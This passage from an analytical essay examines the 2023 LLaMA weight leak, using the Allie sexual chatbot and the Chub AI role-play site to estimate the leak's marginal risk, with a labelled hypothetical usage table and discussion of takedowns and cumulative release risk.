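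The chatbot Allie was built on LLaMA before Llama 2 was released. Meta would hardly have given access to an anonymous developer who wanted to make a sexual chatbot, so Allie probably needed the leak. Allie is also the main example in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 578*, an entry about LLaMA and sexual chatbots. *Incident 578* and Dupré's *People Are Using Meta's New AI to Make Graphic Sexbots* draw on the same Washington Post story, so they are not independent cases.

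The leak had much less to do with Chub AI, a site where people share characters for role-play. Weiss and Sternlicht found that its most popular scenarios involved sexual role-play with child characters. Chub opened in March 2023 but made little money until July, when it launched its own chat service running on Llama 2, whose licence allowed commercial use. By January 2024, Chub was earning more than $1 million a year, according to its founder, who compared the effect of Meta's open release to a gold rush.

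Eight founders, including Chub's, told Weiss and Sternlicht that they had used Meta's models, but the article does not distinguish the leaked LLaMA from Llama 2. The trade began before either model. The companion app Replika had let people flirt with a chatbot since 2016, and developers were building uncensored bots on OpenAI's models before LLaMA existed. Dupré noted that users were swapping tips for getting around the rules of commercial chatbots. No company could cut off developers who used the leaked weights.

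### What a leaky gate can still do

Nobody can recall weights once they are public, but Bengio and colleagues wrote that removing copies from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face is still "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users". A dead link may stop someone who only wants to try something unpleasant, but it won't keep a professional criminal from looking for another copy.

Meta's takedowns probably did not create much of a barrier, since the most popular early re-upload stayed on Hugging Face for almost three months.

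For a few days, the difficulty of using LLaMA probably kept out more people than the takedowns did. The Verge warned in early March that the average internet user would get very little from the download. Matthew Di Ferrante, who had compared the leaked files with Meta's, was an experienced engineer with four large GPUs. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said Meta was now "in the worst place of all". He said the model was still fairly closed to the public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

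Within nine days of the leak, Dalai could install LLaMA with a single command. This removed much of the imbalance Meserole had described, but it helped casual misusers as much as everyone else.

If the gate had held, it would mainly have delayed those casual misusers, who would have had to use an older model or wait for a substitute. It offered the least protection against determined criminals, because they could have lied on the application form or looked for one careless person among thousands of recipients.

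### Marginal risk, applied to Allie

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. For the leak, it is the harmful part of the leak effect, so it excludes harm the same people would have done with other tools.

The maker of the chatbot Allie could not realistically have got LLaMA from Meta, so the leak made Allie possible in its actual form. In March, the alternatives were an older open model, which the maker considered much worse, or a commercial service that might have closed the account. MPT-7B, which was about as good as the smallest LLaMA for writing stories, became available on 5 May, before newspapers wrote about Allie in June.

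Nobody has published figures for the next step, so suppose that Allie opened on 1 April and had 1,000 daily users, of whom 700 would otherwise have had similar conversations with another chatbot and 300 would have had none.

| How the use is counted | Users per day | Days | Total user-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who used Allie until Llama 2 came out | 1,000 | 108 | 108,000 |
| Only the extra users, if nothing before Llama 2 was good enough | 300 | 108 | 32,400 |
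| Only the extra users, if MPT-7B was good enough | 300 | 34 | 10,200 |

In this example, the leak accounts for 9 to 30 per cent of the use that one would attribute to it from a simple count. The true share could be higher, because some of the 700 might have had tamer conversations on a filtered service.

The last step is to decide how much harm each day of use does. An adult acting out a fantasy with a computer may harm nobody. Role-play with child characters is more worrying, and the experts whom Weiss and Sternlicht interviewed disagreed about whether it makes real abuse more or less likely. Without an answer, we can calculate how much use the leak added but not how much harm that use did.

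In June, Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, used similar reasoning to defend LLaMA's release. He told VentureBeat that LLaMA was not dramatically bigger than earlier open models, and that releasing it had made little difference because Falcon was now available and even better. But Falcon's 40-billion-parameter version came out about three months after the leak, so it could not have replaced LLaMA that spring.

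Bengio and colleagues also warned that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. LLaMA was a moderate improvement on GPT-J, MPT-7B improved little on the smallest LLaMA, and Llama 2 was a moderate improvement on the largest LLaMA. Each release might look acceptable when compared only with the one before, but in July 2023 Chub could build a much more convincing chat service than anyone could have built from freely downloadable models in February.
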